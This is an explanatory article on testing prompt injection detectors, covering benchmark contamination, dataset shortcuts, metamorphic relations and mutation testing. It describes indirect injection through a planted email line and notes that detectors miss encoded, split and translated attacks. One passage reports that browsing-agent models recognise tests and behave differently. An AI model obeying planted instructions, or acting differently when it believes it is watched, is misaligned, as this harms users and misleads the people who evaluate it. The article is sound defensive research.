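# Mutation and metamorphic testing for evaluating prompt injection defenses

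## Prompt injection detectors and the benchmarks that grade them

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker places instructions in material the model will read, and tries to make the model follow them instead of instructions from the user or the operator who runs the software. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) ranks prompt injection first in the 2026 edition of its list of risks to such software, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

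A common defense is a detector, a filter that labels incoming text as an injection or as harmless. Developers mostly grade detectors on fixed benchmarks, which test every detector on the same labelled attacks and harmless texts. Testers can instead adapt two methods from software engineering, metamorphic testing and mutation testing. They change the wording or format of a known attack while keeping its meaning, then check whether the detector still catches it.

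### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection works because an application usually joins the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents it has fetched into a single text for the language model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many of the security flaws in these applications to this single channel, because anyone who controls the data can add instructions to it. NIST compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

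In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the injected instructions into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants them in something the application will read later, such as a web page, document or email.

Suppose an AI office assistant summarises incoming mail in plain prose. A supplier sends an email about a delivery date, with a line in the middle asking the assistant to write the summary in rhyme. If the summary comes back in rhyme, an indirect injection has worked. In a direct injection, a user asks the assistant to ignore the operator's rule against verse. A rhyming summary is harmless, but *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) describes the same mechanism in an assistant that can also send mail, where a single planted line causes it to write to people on the attacker's behalf.

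Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, the attempt to get a model past its own safety restrictions. Many public datasets mix the two, which matters when reading the results below.

### What a detector does

A detector checks untrusted text before it reaches the model. It gives the text a score, usually between 0 and 1, where a higher score means an attack is more likely. It blocks text that scores at or above a threshold and passes everything else to the model.

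Detectors differ in how they compute the score. The simplest are rule sets, which search for character patterns common in attacks; *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) used 26 such pattern detectors with a threshold of 0.7. Others are classifiers, small language models trained on labelled examples. ProtectAI and deepset have both released classifiers based on DeBERTa-v3, and Meta has released two under the name Prompt Guard 2. A third option is to ask a general-purpose model whether the text contains an injection. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) did this with the open model Qwen2.5-7B and used the probability the model assigned to answering yes as the score.

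The operator chooses the threshold, and a lower one catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Biswas set the thresholds of ProtectAI's second classifier and both Meta classifiers so that each would flag about 1% of the harmless prompts in one public dataset, then tested them on other data without changing the thresholds. They missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the dataset. False alarms also rose above 1%, with ProtectAI's classifier flagging 40% of a set of harmless emails and tables and 46% of harmless prompts that contained words typical of attacks.

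A detector leaves the model behind it unchanged. Developers can also train the model to resist planted instructions, or build safeguards into the surrounding system, such as output checks and monitoring. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) describes industry practice as a combination of these layers. A tester can evaluate a detector by comparing its verdict on each text with a label, but to test the other layers, the tester has to run the model or the whole application and look at what it did.

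### Missed attacks, false alarms and successful attacks

A detector can err by passing an attack (a missed attack) or flagging harmless text (a false alarm). In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained a classifier and tested it on 1,229 prompts. The counts below are averages over three training runs, rounded to whole prompts.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
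| Attacks | 533 (caught) | 278 (missed) | 811 |
| Harmless texts | 24 (false alarms) | 394 (correctly passed) | 418 |

The classifier missed 278 of 811 attacks, or 34%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless texts that it flagged, was 24 of 418, or 6%. Its accuracy was 75%, but accuracy combines both errors into one number and doesn't show which kind a classifier makes. The deepset classifier reached a similar accuracy of 73% on this test, yet it caught every attack and flagged 332 of the 418 harmless texts. Because two thirds of the texts are attacks, a rule that flags every text would score 66% on accuracy. That rule also beats the first classifier, by 79.5 to 77.9, on F1, a popular score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were justified.

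Researchers also report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Because the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, it measures how well a detector ranks texts but not how well it blocks them. Akinrele and Gowda center their evaluation on this distinction. In Biswas's study, for example, the prompted Qwen model had an AUC of 0.909 on one group of indirect injections but missed 80.5% of them at its frozen threshold.

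An attack that gets past a detector may still fail on the model. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their aim on the protected system. Biswas ran 210 indirect injections against two small open models that had no other defense, and 41% of them worked on one model and 43% on the other. ProtectAI's classifier missed 143 of the 210, or 68%, but only 26% of the 210 both got past it and worked on the larger model. The same detector and attacks therefore yield a failure rate of 68% if the tester counts every missed attack, or 26% if the tester counts only those that also worked. Some benchmarks count every missed attack as a success. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), for example, defines success as getting past the detector. The classifier deserves no credit for the gap between the two figures, since the attacks it missed worked about as often as the ones it caught.

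### What a fixed benchmark offers

Without a shared test, each vendor can choose its own data and threshold. Goehausen and Sousa identify two practices that make published scores hard to compare: tuning the threshold separately for each dataset and not reporting it. They test their own detector on 16 public benchmarks with 12,111 texts, using one threshold for all of them, chosen to keep false alarms at or below 1%. Their test harness also fingerprints the files that load the data, so users can check that a later run used the same texts.

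A fixed benchmark is useful because it tests every detector on the same texts, which lets other people repeat the test and compare scores from year to year. Someone has already labeled which texts are attacks, so scoring is mechanical.

Many of the benchmarks are small, though. *Beyond Pattern Matching* used five public datasets that it calls standard in the field, and four supplied fewer than 400 items. The deepset test set has 116 texts, 60 of them injections. A detector that catches 48 of those 60 has a detection rate of 80%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, so two detectors would have to differ by a lot to be told apart on this test set.

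### Why the score can mislead

A test of unseen attacks should contain attacks that the detector's developers did not train on. This is hard to guarantee with public lists, because developers also train on public data. An audit of the training data for one safety filter, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), found that 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, a public test set, overlapped with that data, with 176 of 1,964 matching word for word. The overlap was 27.1% for a Russian set of prompt injections but 0.07% for an English set translated from the same original items. The audit compared runs of three words, which cannot detect a translated copy, so a low overlap figure is weak evidence that a test contains no training data.

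Overlap between training and test data inflates some scores more than others. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) examined two jailbreak datasets, one for training and one for testing, that draw on the same collection of chatbot conversations. F1 fell by only 2 to 3 points on 412 test prompts picked for their distance from the training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a study of ten safety filters, reports a much larger drop in performance, 57.2%, on newly written prompts and suggests contamination as a possible cause. The new prompts may also be harder, and the drop alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

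Akhi's comparison is cleaner because it tests the same model with the same settings twice. The first test used a random tenth of the training pool, set aside for testing, and the classifier got every text right. But the prompts came from shared templates, and 70.1% of the test texts had the same first 50 characters as some training text. The second test used new documents and new attack lines, and added three types of attack absent from the training data: encoded text, instructions split into parts, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%.

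A repeat of the experiment suggests that the difference came partly from attack types missing from the training data, not only from near-duplicates. The classifier caught all 323 attacks of familiar types, even though their wording was new, and every attack it missed belonged to a type absent from training. When Akhi added just 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the training data, accuracy on the remaining attacks of those types and the harmless texts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. But the main test had no harmless texts in encoded or split form, so it could not show that the classifier had also begun to treat encoding itself as an attack. On a separate set that included such texts, the share of harmless encoded texts that the classifier correctly passed fell from 92.0% to 9.3%.

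Near-copies of one prompt can appear in several public datasets under conflicting labels, which Goehausen and Sousa call the most common hidden fault in benchmarks that combine such datasets. When a benchmark tests a whole application, the model may also detect that it is being tested. In *WARP*, a study of web-browsing agents, six leading models classified more than half of the recorded runs from each of four published injection benchmarks as evaluations. Telling the models that they were in a test lowered the measured attack success rate.

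### Leaving out a whole dataset

Every dataset also has characteristic features, such as a typical length, a layout or a recurring topic. If one dataset contains only attacks and another only office emails, a classifier can score well by recognising which dataset a text came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) set out to measure how much this shortcut raises scores on ordinary tests.

The study pools 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover indirect injections in emails and tool outputs, attempts to extract a password, jailbreaks and openly harmful requests, along with harmless material such as the Enron email archive. The detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes a text.

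Fomin graded the probes in two ways. Standard cross-validation shuffles all the texts together, divides them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, Fomin removed each dataset in turn, trained on all the others, and tested on the one removed. Fomin counted two password datasets with identical instructions as one, which left 17 rounds.

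With activations from the model Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 on unseen datasets. Put as an error, the chance that a harmless text outranks an attack went from 0.4% to 8.8%, about twenty times as high. Across four models from three families the gap ran from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Six datasets come with an official test portion, and for these Fomin compared accuracy directly:

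| Dataset | Contents | Other texts from it in training | Dataset unseen | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | jailbreaks, injections, harmless texts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | jailbreaks, role-play, harmless texts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | injections, harmless texts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
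| safeguard | context manipulation, harmless texts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns rest on different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little. The large ones are hard to explain away.

Copied attacks do not explain the gap, because the exact duplicates Fomin found across datasets were all harmless texts. Patterns specific to each dataset are a more plausible explanation. A classifier trained to name the source of a text was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing, and in 11 of the 17 datasets the source alone determines the label, because the texts are all malicious or all harmless. Yet a gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that contain both kinds of text. Fomin also found that 14 of the probe's 50 most influential features depend on particular datasets, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 point, so Fomin does not claim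 that they cause the gap. Seven standard remedies failed to close it, and the best gained 0.7 points.

The study is a limited guide to injection detectors because much of its data concerns jailbreaks and harmful requests, and its probes need access to a model's internals, which most commercial filters lack. The released classifiers did no better on its data, however. ProtectAI's caught 8% of the indirect injections, while deepset's caught nearly all of them but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless texts. A more basic limit is that an unseen dataset differs from the training data in topic, format, length and type of attack all at once, so when a detector fails on it, the tester has little evidence of which difference caused the failure.

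### The argument for varied tests

Varying a known attack promises to fix that. The tester starts from one attack, the seed, and applies a mutation operator, a defined change such as a paraphrase or a misspelling, to produce a variant. If the detector catches the seed and misses the variant, the tester knows what changed. A detector is robust, in the sense that matters here, if its verdicts stay correct under changes that leave the meaning of a text alone. The claim that variants measure this well rests on four premises:

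1. The variants are still attacks.
2. The tester can tell if the defense held.
3. The variants cover the variation that matters.
4. Results on the variants carry over to real attackers.

Therefore, varied tests measure a detector's robustness better than a fixed list does.

Rewording an attack may remove the instruction that made it an attack. A detector that passes the result is then right, but the tester records a miss. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), which mutates harmful prompts automatically, runs four automated checks on its variants to catch this problem and the near-copies that careless mutation also produces. Testers can easily judge whether a defense held if they only look at what the detector flagged, but it is much harder if they need to know whether the attack worked. Biswas's 68% and 26% show how much the result depends on which of these they measure.

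Gaps in test coverage can go unnoticed. If Akhi had varied only the wording of familiar attack types, the classifier would have looked perfect, and its weakness on encoded text would have stayed hidden. Real attackers can also study a defense and build an adaptive attack that may resemble none of the tester's variants.

A fixed list has to meet the same four conditions. It is easier to be sure that its texts are attacks, because people can check the labels once and reuse them. But its coverage is weaker, because it stops growing once the list is frozen, and it is less realistic, because developers can train on it while attackers change their methods. Variants can therefore fall short of all four conditions and still be better than a fixed list, as long as they gain more in coverage and realism than they lose through doubtful labels and verdicts.

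## Metamorphic relations and the oracle problem

A tester can generate a thousand variants of one attack in minutes, but the variants are unlabelled, so the tester still needs a way to tell which of the detector's verdicts are right. Software engineers encountered this difficulty decades ago and call it the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing began as an answer to it.

### Outputs that nobody can check

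A test oracle is a way to determine whether a program's output is correct. Often it is a list of expected answers. Some programs have no such list, and in 1982 Elaine Weyuker called these programs non-testable. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) quotes her description of one kind, programs that people write "to determine the answer in the first place".

In other cases an oracle is possible but takes too much work to build. *Metamorphic Testing for Cybersecurity* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of software that validates websites' security certificates. To decide whether the software was right to accept a particular certificate, a tester would more or less have to write the validation software again, and the second version could also have bugs.

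Testers without an oracle can check only a few outputs by hand. They can also look for behavior that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash. Fuzz testing, which feeds a program many random or malformed inputs, mostly works this way. This approach misses any fault that produces a wrong but normal-looking answer.

When a detector misses an injection, it returns an ordinary score and lets the text through, so its output alone doesn't reveal the fault. The labels in a fixed benchmark serve as an oracle for the texts it contains, but they don't cover any other text, including paraphrases of those texts.

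### Comparing related runs

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) began with tests that a program had already passed. Testers usually set these aside because they revealed no fault. Chen and colleagues instead assumed that the program was faulty despite its correct answer, and used each passed test to build new ones that might reveal the fault.

One of their examples is a program that looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range to search. The list is 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, and the program correctly finds 25 in position 6. A mistake in one line makes it skip an entry whenever it moves to the right half of the range, but this search still succeeds because the skipped entry is 18. The new tests look up 18 and 40, the two neighbours of 25, which must be in positions 5 and 7, and the program finds neither.

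A tester could check those answers by reading the list. Their example of a route-finding program is harder to check, because confirming that a path is the shortest means ruling out every other path. But if all links work in both directions, the shortest distance from c to a must equal that from a to c. The faulty program in the example gives a distance of 34 from c to a, by way of d and b. In a large network, nobody could tell whether 34 is right. Running the return trip and the two legs through b as new tests reveals the fault, because the distances don't agree.

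Rules like this are metamorphic relations. The current definition, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give it in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, starts from the function f that the program is meant to compute, with inputs from a set X and outputs in a set Y. A metamorphic relation is a relation

R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, with n ≥ 2,

over several inputs x₁, …, xₙ and their outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), which must hold if the program is correct. Most relations in this field involve two inputs, and Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, writes them as an implication:

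Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

If the inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the relation Rₒ. For the route finder, Rᵢ is "the same trip in the opposite direction" and Rₒ is "the same distance". The tester derives the metamorphic relation from f, the intended behavior, and checks it on the actual program.

The procedure then has five steps:

1. Choose a seed, x₁.
2. Apply a transformation that fits Rᵢ.
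3. Take the result as the variant, x₂.
4. Run the program on both.
5. Compare the outputs. If they do not satisfy Rₒ, the pair is a violation.

Some relations restrict the choice of seed. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, call these restrictions preconditions. One precondition of the route relation is that the map has no one-way streets.

The standard illustration is a program that computes sines. For any angle x in degrees, sin(x) = sin(180 − x). Chen, Kuo and colleagues take 32.875 degrees as the seed, which makes the variant 147.125 degrees. A correct program returns about 0.543 for both. If the programmer forgot to convert degrees to radians, the unit that most mathematical software expects, the program returns 0.994 for the seed and 0.505 for the variant. These answers differ by far more than rounding can explain, so the tester can tell that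 the program is faulty even without knowing what either sine should be.

### The same steps on a detector

For example, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 might score a known injection at 0.97 and a paraphrase of it at 0.31. Under the metamorphic relation, two texts with the same meaning must get the same verdict. The detector flags the original but passes the paraphrase, so the pair violates the relation.

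This result depends on the threshold. The pair breaks the relation at any threshold above 0.31 and up to 0.97. At 0.3 the detector would flag both texts, and at 0.98 it would pass both, so the relation would hold. A violation rate therefore means little unless the tester sets the threshold beforehand and reports it.

Comparing verdicts also doesn't measure how much the score changed. If a paraphrase lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.55, the verdict stays the same, but a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a violation. The tester can instead count a violation when the scores differ by more than some tolerance, but must then justify that tolerance. The verdict is still what matters to an operator who blocks or passes each text.

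Some detectors are prompted language models, which, according to Zheng and colleagues, can answer the same text differently on two runs, even at settings that should make them repeatable. A tester who runs the seed and the variant once each might then blame the paraphrase for a difference that came from chance. Barr and colleagues describe a form of metamorphic testing for such programs in which the tester analyzes the outputs statistically instead of requiring two of them to be equal.

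### Similar methods

Metamorphic testing is easy to confuse with several other methods that also run a program on many inputs or change existing inputs.

In differential testing, the tester runs several programs on the same input and looks for disagreements, whereas a metamorphic test uses one program and several inputs. A differential tester could, for example, run the ProtectAI and Meta classifiers on the same email and investigate whenever their verdicts differ. Certificate researchers did this with several independently written validation programs. Chen, Kuo and colleagues point out that a disagreement doesn't show which program is right, and that all of them could be wrong. Detectors trained on the same public data are especially likely to share mistakes.

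Property-based testing is closer to metamorphic testing. The tester states a property that must hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to search for a counterexample. Many of these properties concern a single run, such as "the score lies between 0 and 1". Segura and colleagues distinguish invariants, which must hold in every execution, from metamorphic relations, which connect different executions. The methods overlap because a tester can write a metamorphic relation as a property that calls the program twice and compares the results, and a property-based tool can check it.

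Data augmentation often uses the same transformations. Developers paraphrase or misspell training examples and add the results to the training data so that the model learns to handle such changes. A detector trained on one kind of change should do well on tests that use the same kind, so these tests can be contaminated just as fixed benchmarks can. Training on transformed examples can also cause false positives, as when Akhi's classifier began to flag harmless encoded texts.

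An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. If the original and altered texts should get the same verdict but do not, the pair also violates a metamorphic relation. The person making an adversarial example typically tries many changes and keeps one that works. This proves that at least one damaging change exists, but it does not measure how often such changes cause a wrong verdict. A tester can measure that rate over a defined set of changes by fixing the transformations in advance and counting every valid pair.

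### Relations that require a change

The relations so far are all invariance relations, which require the seed and the variant to get the same output. Other relations require the output to change in a stated direction, or at least not to change in the opposite direction.

In a search engine, for example, adding a second keyword to a query should never increase the number of results. When Segura and colleagues tried this on Google, "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, so the relation held. Chen, Kuo and colleagues recount an earlier test of Microsoft's Live Search that broadened the query instead. A search for a random string of letters returned 11,783 results. A search for pages containing either that string or another one should have returned at least as many, but it returned none. At least one of the two counts had to be wrong, even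 though the search engine hadn't crashed and nobody knew the correct number.

Some relations require opposite behavior from the two runs. Such a relation can detect the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, software that many websites use to encrypt connections. One computer could send another a short message and state its length, and the other would send the message back. In the relation that Chen, Kuo and colleagues propose, the seed is a message with the correct stated length, and the variant is the same message with a stated length that is too large. A correct program replies to the seed and discards the variant. The faulty one replied to both, so an invariance relation would not have detected the bug.

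A similar relation is possible for injection detectors. The supplier's email from the earlier example is an injection only because it contains the planted request for rhyme. Removing that line makes the email harmless, so the detector's verdict must change from flagged to passed. The relation works only if the tester knows exactly which part of the text is the attack and something harmless remains after removing it. Indirect injections often meet both conditions, but a direct injection may consist entirely of the attack.

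### A precedent in security testing

Software security researchers have used both kinds of relation to find previously unknown faults. Chen, Kuo and colleagues tested four obfuscators, tools that make a program hard for people to read without changing its behavior. Using 500 randomly generated programs as seeds, they found bugs or other problems in all four.

A bug in the obfuscator Tigress made a condition in the program always true. A tester who compared the obfuscated program with the original would notice only on inputs for which the condition should have been false. The metamorphic test instead used two versions of the source program that behave identically, one with the condition reversed and its two branches swapped. After obfuscation, each version always followed its first branch, so their results differed on every input. On the input the researchers ran, one returned 990 and the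 other 1,010. A well-chosen relation can therefore reveal a fault on inputs where a direct comparison would miss it. Still, Chen, Kuo and colleagues expect metamorphic testing to find slightly fewer faults in general than a true oracle would.

The largest body of work concerns access control in web systems, where testers check whether users can open pages they have no right to see. A table of which users may open each page would serve as an oracle, but large systems often have no such table. In *Metamorphic Security Testing for Web Systems*, Mai, Pastore and colleagues (2019) instead use a relation based on the menus and links that the system shows each user. If the system never offers a user a link to a page, that user should not be able to open the page by typing its address.

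The tool first logs in as each user, follows the links it finds and records their addresses. A seed is a recorded sequence of one user's actions, and the variant is the same sequence with another user's login details. The relation requires the two users to receive different pages if the second user has no link to the page, the second user does not supervise the first, and the first user did not get an error message. In the paper's example, a tester and a developer can both open a statistics page through their menus, so the relation does not apply to it. Only one of them can reach another page through the menus, but both get the same content, so the tool reports a violation.

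Mai and colleagues found that existing methods could not automate an oracle for 41 of the 90 testing activities in OWASP's guide to testing web systems. Their 22 metamorphic relations could handle 16 of those 41. When tried on a commercial health-care system and on Jenkins, a widely used server for building software, the relations found 10 of the 12 vulnerabilities they targeted, and only 32 of 6,401 variants caused false alarms. But the version of Jenkins they tested had 20 known vulnerabilities that an attacker could trigger from its web pages. The relations targeted only eight of the 20 and found six.

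In *Metamorphic Testing for Web System Security*, Bayati Chaleshtari, Pastore and colleagues (2022) extended the catalog to 76 relations and added the content management system Joomla. They found 85% of the targeted vulnerabilities, and at most 0.19% of variants caused false alarms. One of the vulnerabilities, in Jenkins, was new.

These false-alarm rates don't reliably predict those for tests of injection detectors. When a tool replaces one user's login with another's, the change is unambiguous. The false alarms in the study by Mai and colleagues arose because the tool hadn't found every link in Jenkins and so wrongly concluded that some users had no access to certain pages. A paraphrase test instead depends on the meaning staying the same, which is much harder for software to establish. In a manual check that Terragni describes, only about 62% of 937 violations by language models on ordinary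 language tasks were real faults.

### What the comparison can miss

A detector that passes every text always gives the seed and the variant the same verdict, as does one that blocks every text. Both therefore have a violation rate of zero on invariance relations, although the first offers no protection and the second makes the application useless.

Ranking detectors by violation rate alone can put a useful detector behind one that passes everything. Suppose a detector catches each attack with a probability of 95%, and its errors on a seed and its variant are independent. It will give different verdicts on 9.5% of the pairs, while the detector that passes everything never does. Real detectors can come close to these extremes. The deepset classifier caught every attack in Akhi's test but also flagged most of the harmless texts. If it flags variants as readily, an invariance test that uses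 only attacks as seeds will make it look perfectly robust.

Relations that require the verdict to change catch both a detector that flags everything and one that flags nothing, because each gives the same verdict on the supplier's email with and without the planted line.

More broadly, consistent errors satisfy the relation. If the sine program returned exactly twice the correct value, it would give 1.086 for both 32.875 and 147.125 degrees, and the test would miss the error. A detector that misses an attack and all its paraphrases would also pass. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts all correct behavior, and sound if everything it accepts is correct. A valid metamorphic relation is complete, because a correct program always satisfies it, but it isn't sound, because an incorrect program may satisfy it as well.

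A violation shows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which one. In the example with degrees and radians, both were wrong. A detector has only two possible verdicts, so if two texts deserve the same verdict but get different ones, exactly one verdict is wrong. The comparison doesn't show whether the detector missed an attack in one text or raised a false alarm on the other.

Sometimes the fault is in the test input. Chen, Kuo and colleagues ran the obfuscator Obfuscator-LLVM several times on one program. The rewritten versions should have behaved identically, but they printed 10000022 on some runs and 14195494 on another. The researchers traced the difference to the original program, which used a variable before giving it a value, so its result was unpredictable even before obfuscation.

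In other cases, a relation is violated even though the program works as its developers intended, because the relation expresses what someone else wanted from it. *Verification and validation of bioinformatics software without a gold standard*, a study of programs that match DNA fragments to a reference genome, lists this as a possible cause. For example, a vendor might sell a detector for English text only. If it catches an attack in English but lets the translation through, the vendor can say that translations are outside its scope, but an operator with customers in several countries still needs protection from translated attacks.

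### When the seed is a known attack

Metamorphic testing was originally meant to test programs without knowing the correct output for any single input. Testers of injection detectors usually know the correct output for their seeds, because they take them from a labelled benchmark. If a transformation preserves the property that determined a seed's label, the variant has the same label. The tester can then check the detector's verdict on the variant directly, without comparing it with the verdict on the seed.

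The two checks give different results. Suppose a tester makes one variant of each of 100 known attacks, with this outcome:

| Seed | Variant | Pairs | Invariance relation | Errors according to the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| caught | caught | 50 | holds | none |
| caught | missed | 20 | violated | variant |
| missed | caught | 5 | violated | seed |
| missed | missed | 25 | holds | seed and variant |

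The violation rate is 25%, from the two middle rows. However, the detector missed 45 of the 100 variants, which are the 20 in the second row and the 25 in the last row, where it missed both versions of the attack. Comparing the two versions cannot by itself reveal these consistent errors. In the five violations in the third row, the change helped the detector. A measure of how often a change defeats the detector therefore excludes those five and counts the 20 losses among the 70 seeds that the detector caught.

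Inherited labels also expose a detector that passes everything, because it misses every attack variant. A detector that blocks everything still gets a perfect score on these variants, so the tester also needs harmless seeds, whose variants inherit the label "harmless" and should pass.

The use of a relation to label new texts is all that remains of the metamorphic idea. According to Terragni, the method's main economic advantage is that a relation, once defined, can serve as the oracle for any number of generated tests. A tester could turn a few hundred labelled attacks into many thousands of labelled variants without anyone reading each variant.

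All of this depends on the change preserving the label. If the seed asked the assistant to write its summary in rhyme, and the paraphrase that scored 0.31 only mentions that some customers like rhyming summaries, the detector was right to pass it. The seed's label could also be wrong. The scores of 0.97 and 0.31 can't distinguish either case from a real detector error.

A small share of bad variants can distort the result considerably. Let p be the share of variants that are still attacks, m the share of those that the detector misses, and f the share of the remaining, harmless variants that it flags. If the tester labels every variant as an attack, the measured miss rate is

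p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f).

Suppose 90% of the variants are still attacks, and the detector misses 10% of these and flags 5% of the harmless ones. If every variant is counted as an attack, the measured miss rate is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 18.5%, nearly twice the true figure. The distortion is worst for good detectors, and one that made no mistakes would still appear to miss 10% of the attacks.

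## Two meanings of mutation in testing

Every test described so far changes the input and leaves the detector unchanged. In software engineering, however, "mutation testing" usually means grading a set of tests by changing the program, rerunning the tests and checking whether any of them fails.

Work on prompt injection mostly uses "mutation" for changes to the attack text, while in software testing it can also mean faults planted in a program to evaluate its test suite. Similar numbers can therefore have opposite meanings. A test suite is good if it detects 90% of the planted faults, but a detector is bad if 90% of mutated attacks get past it.

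### Changing the program

The tester makes many copies of a program, each with one small fault, such as a reversed comparison or a deleted statement. These copies are called program mutants. A test kills a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original program's. A mutant that no test kills is called live, or surviving.

The course notes *Lecture 2* use a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. It returns a if a < b, and b otherwise. The table shows what the function and three mutants return for two tests.

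| Version | min(2, 1) | min(1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Tests a > b instead | 2 | 2 |
| Always returns b | 1 | 2 |
| Tests a ≤ b instead | 1 | 1 |

A suite that contains only min(2, 1) kills the first mutant, but the one that always returns b survives. The survivor tells the tester what is missing, namely a test in which a is the smaller number. The mutant with a ≤ b is different, because it departs from the original only when the two numbers are equal, and then it doesn't matter which one the function returns. No test can kill it. It is an equivalent mutant, and the tester has to leave it out of the count:

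mutation score = killed / (total − equivalent)

Suppose a tester makes 100 mutants, of which 10 are equivalent, and the suite kills 72. The score excludes the equivalent mutants, so it is 72/90, or 0.80, and the other 18 non-equivalent mutants are live. A tester who overlooked the equivalent mutants would report 0.72, and by that calculation even a perfect suite could not score above 0.90.

### Why small faults might be enough

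Real faults can be far more complicated than a reversed comparison, so the case for testing with small faults rests on two assumptions. The competent-programmer assumption is that a program is either correct or close to a correct one. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) describes the second, the coupling effect, in which tests that reveal simple errors often reveal much more complex ones too.

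Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, show how the argument works. Let f be the function that the program P should compute, and let Φ be a set of programs close to P. By the competent-programmer assumption, either P or some program in Φ computes f. Suppose that a set of test inputs D meets two conditions:

1. P gives the right answer, f(x), for every x in D.
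2. Every program in Φ is either equivalent to P or gives a different answer from P for some x in D.

Then P is correct. If it were not, some program Q in Φ would compute f. Q would not be equivalent to P, so it would disagree with P on some input in D. But P and Q both give f(x) on every input x in D, which is a contradiction.

The tester still needs an oracle to check the first condition. The second is impractical to check in full because Φ is usually enormous, so testers use only the mutants with a single small change and rely on the coupling effect for the rest of Φ.

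Budd and colleagues proved that this works for decision tables, simple programs that match a list of yes-or-no conditions against rules. A table with n conditions and m rules has at most 2nm mutants of the kind they define. Under certain assumptions, inputs that kill all these mutants also rule out every other table with the same conditions and actions. One assumption is that no two rules lead to the same actions, and the proof fails without it. As a counterexample, they give two tables that agree on eight inputs, which are enough to kill every mutant of one table, but disagree on another input.

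For ordinary programs, they offer examples instead of a proof. One is a FORTRAN statistics routine that sorts values into intervals. A planted fault makes it read the upper limit of the data where it should read the number of intervals. One mutant changes a different line, so that the routine compares a value with 1 instead of with that limit. To kill this mutant, the tester needs data with an upper limit below 1. Such data also exposes the planted fault, because the number of intervals becomes zero or less and the routine tries to use an array entry that doesn't exist.

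### Evidence from real faults

Andrews et al. (2005) found that generated mutants resemble real faults, while faults planted by hand seem harder to detect. In a much larger study, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) used 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs and about 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared the developers' test suite with and without a test that exposes the fault. If the fault is coupled to mutants, adding that test should also kill some mutants that the rest of the suite missed.

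A coupled mutant existed for 73% of the faults. Of the other 95 faults, 32 needed new or stronger operators, and for 63 the researchers could think of no obvious operator that would produce a coupled mutant.

The 73% figure overstates the link, because a new test often runs code that no earlier test had run, and that alone kills many mutants. Such tests killed 28 additional mutants on average. Tests that ran no new code killed an average of two and raised the mutation score in 59% of cases.

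Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, found a similar rate at Google. For 1,043 of 1,502 high-priority bugs (about 70%), mutation testing would have shown developers a live mutant when they introduced the bug, and the test added with the eventual fix kills that mutant. The researchers inspected 50 of the remaining bugs and found no suitable mutation operator for 23. Mutation testing can't reveal bugs in the specification, because it checks whether developers implemented an algorithm correctly, not whether they chose the right one.

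The main objection is that a larger test suite tends to kill more mutants and find more real faults simply because it has more tests. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, drew random suites from large pools of tests for Java and C programs. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection lay between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, but only between about 0.05 and 0.20 among suites of equal size. One reason is that only about 1% of the mutants behaved much like the fault in question, so the rest added noise to the score.

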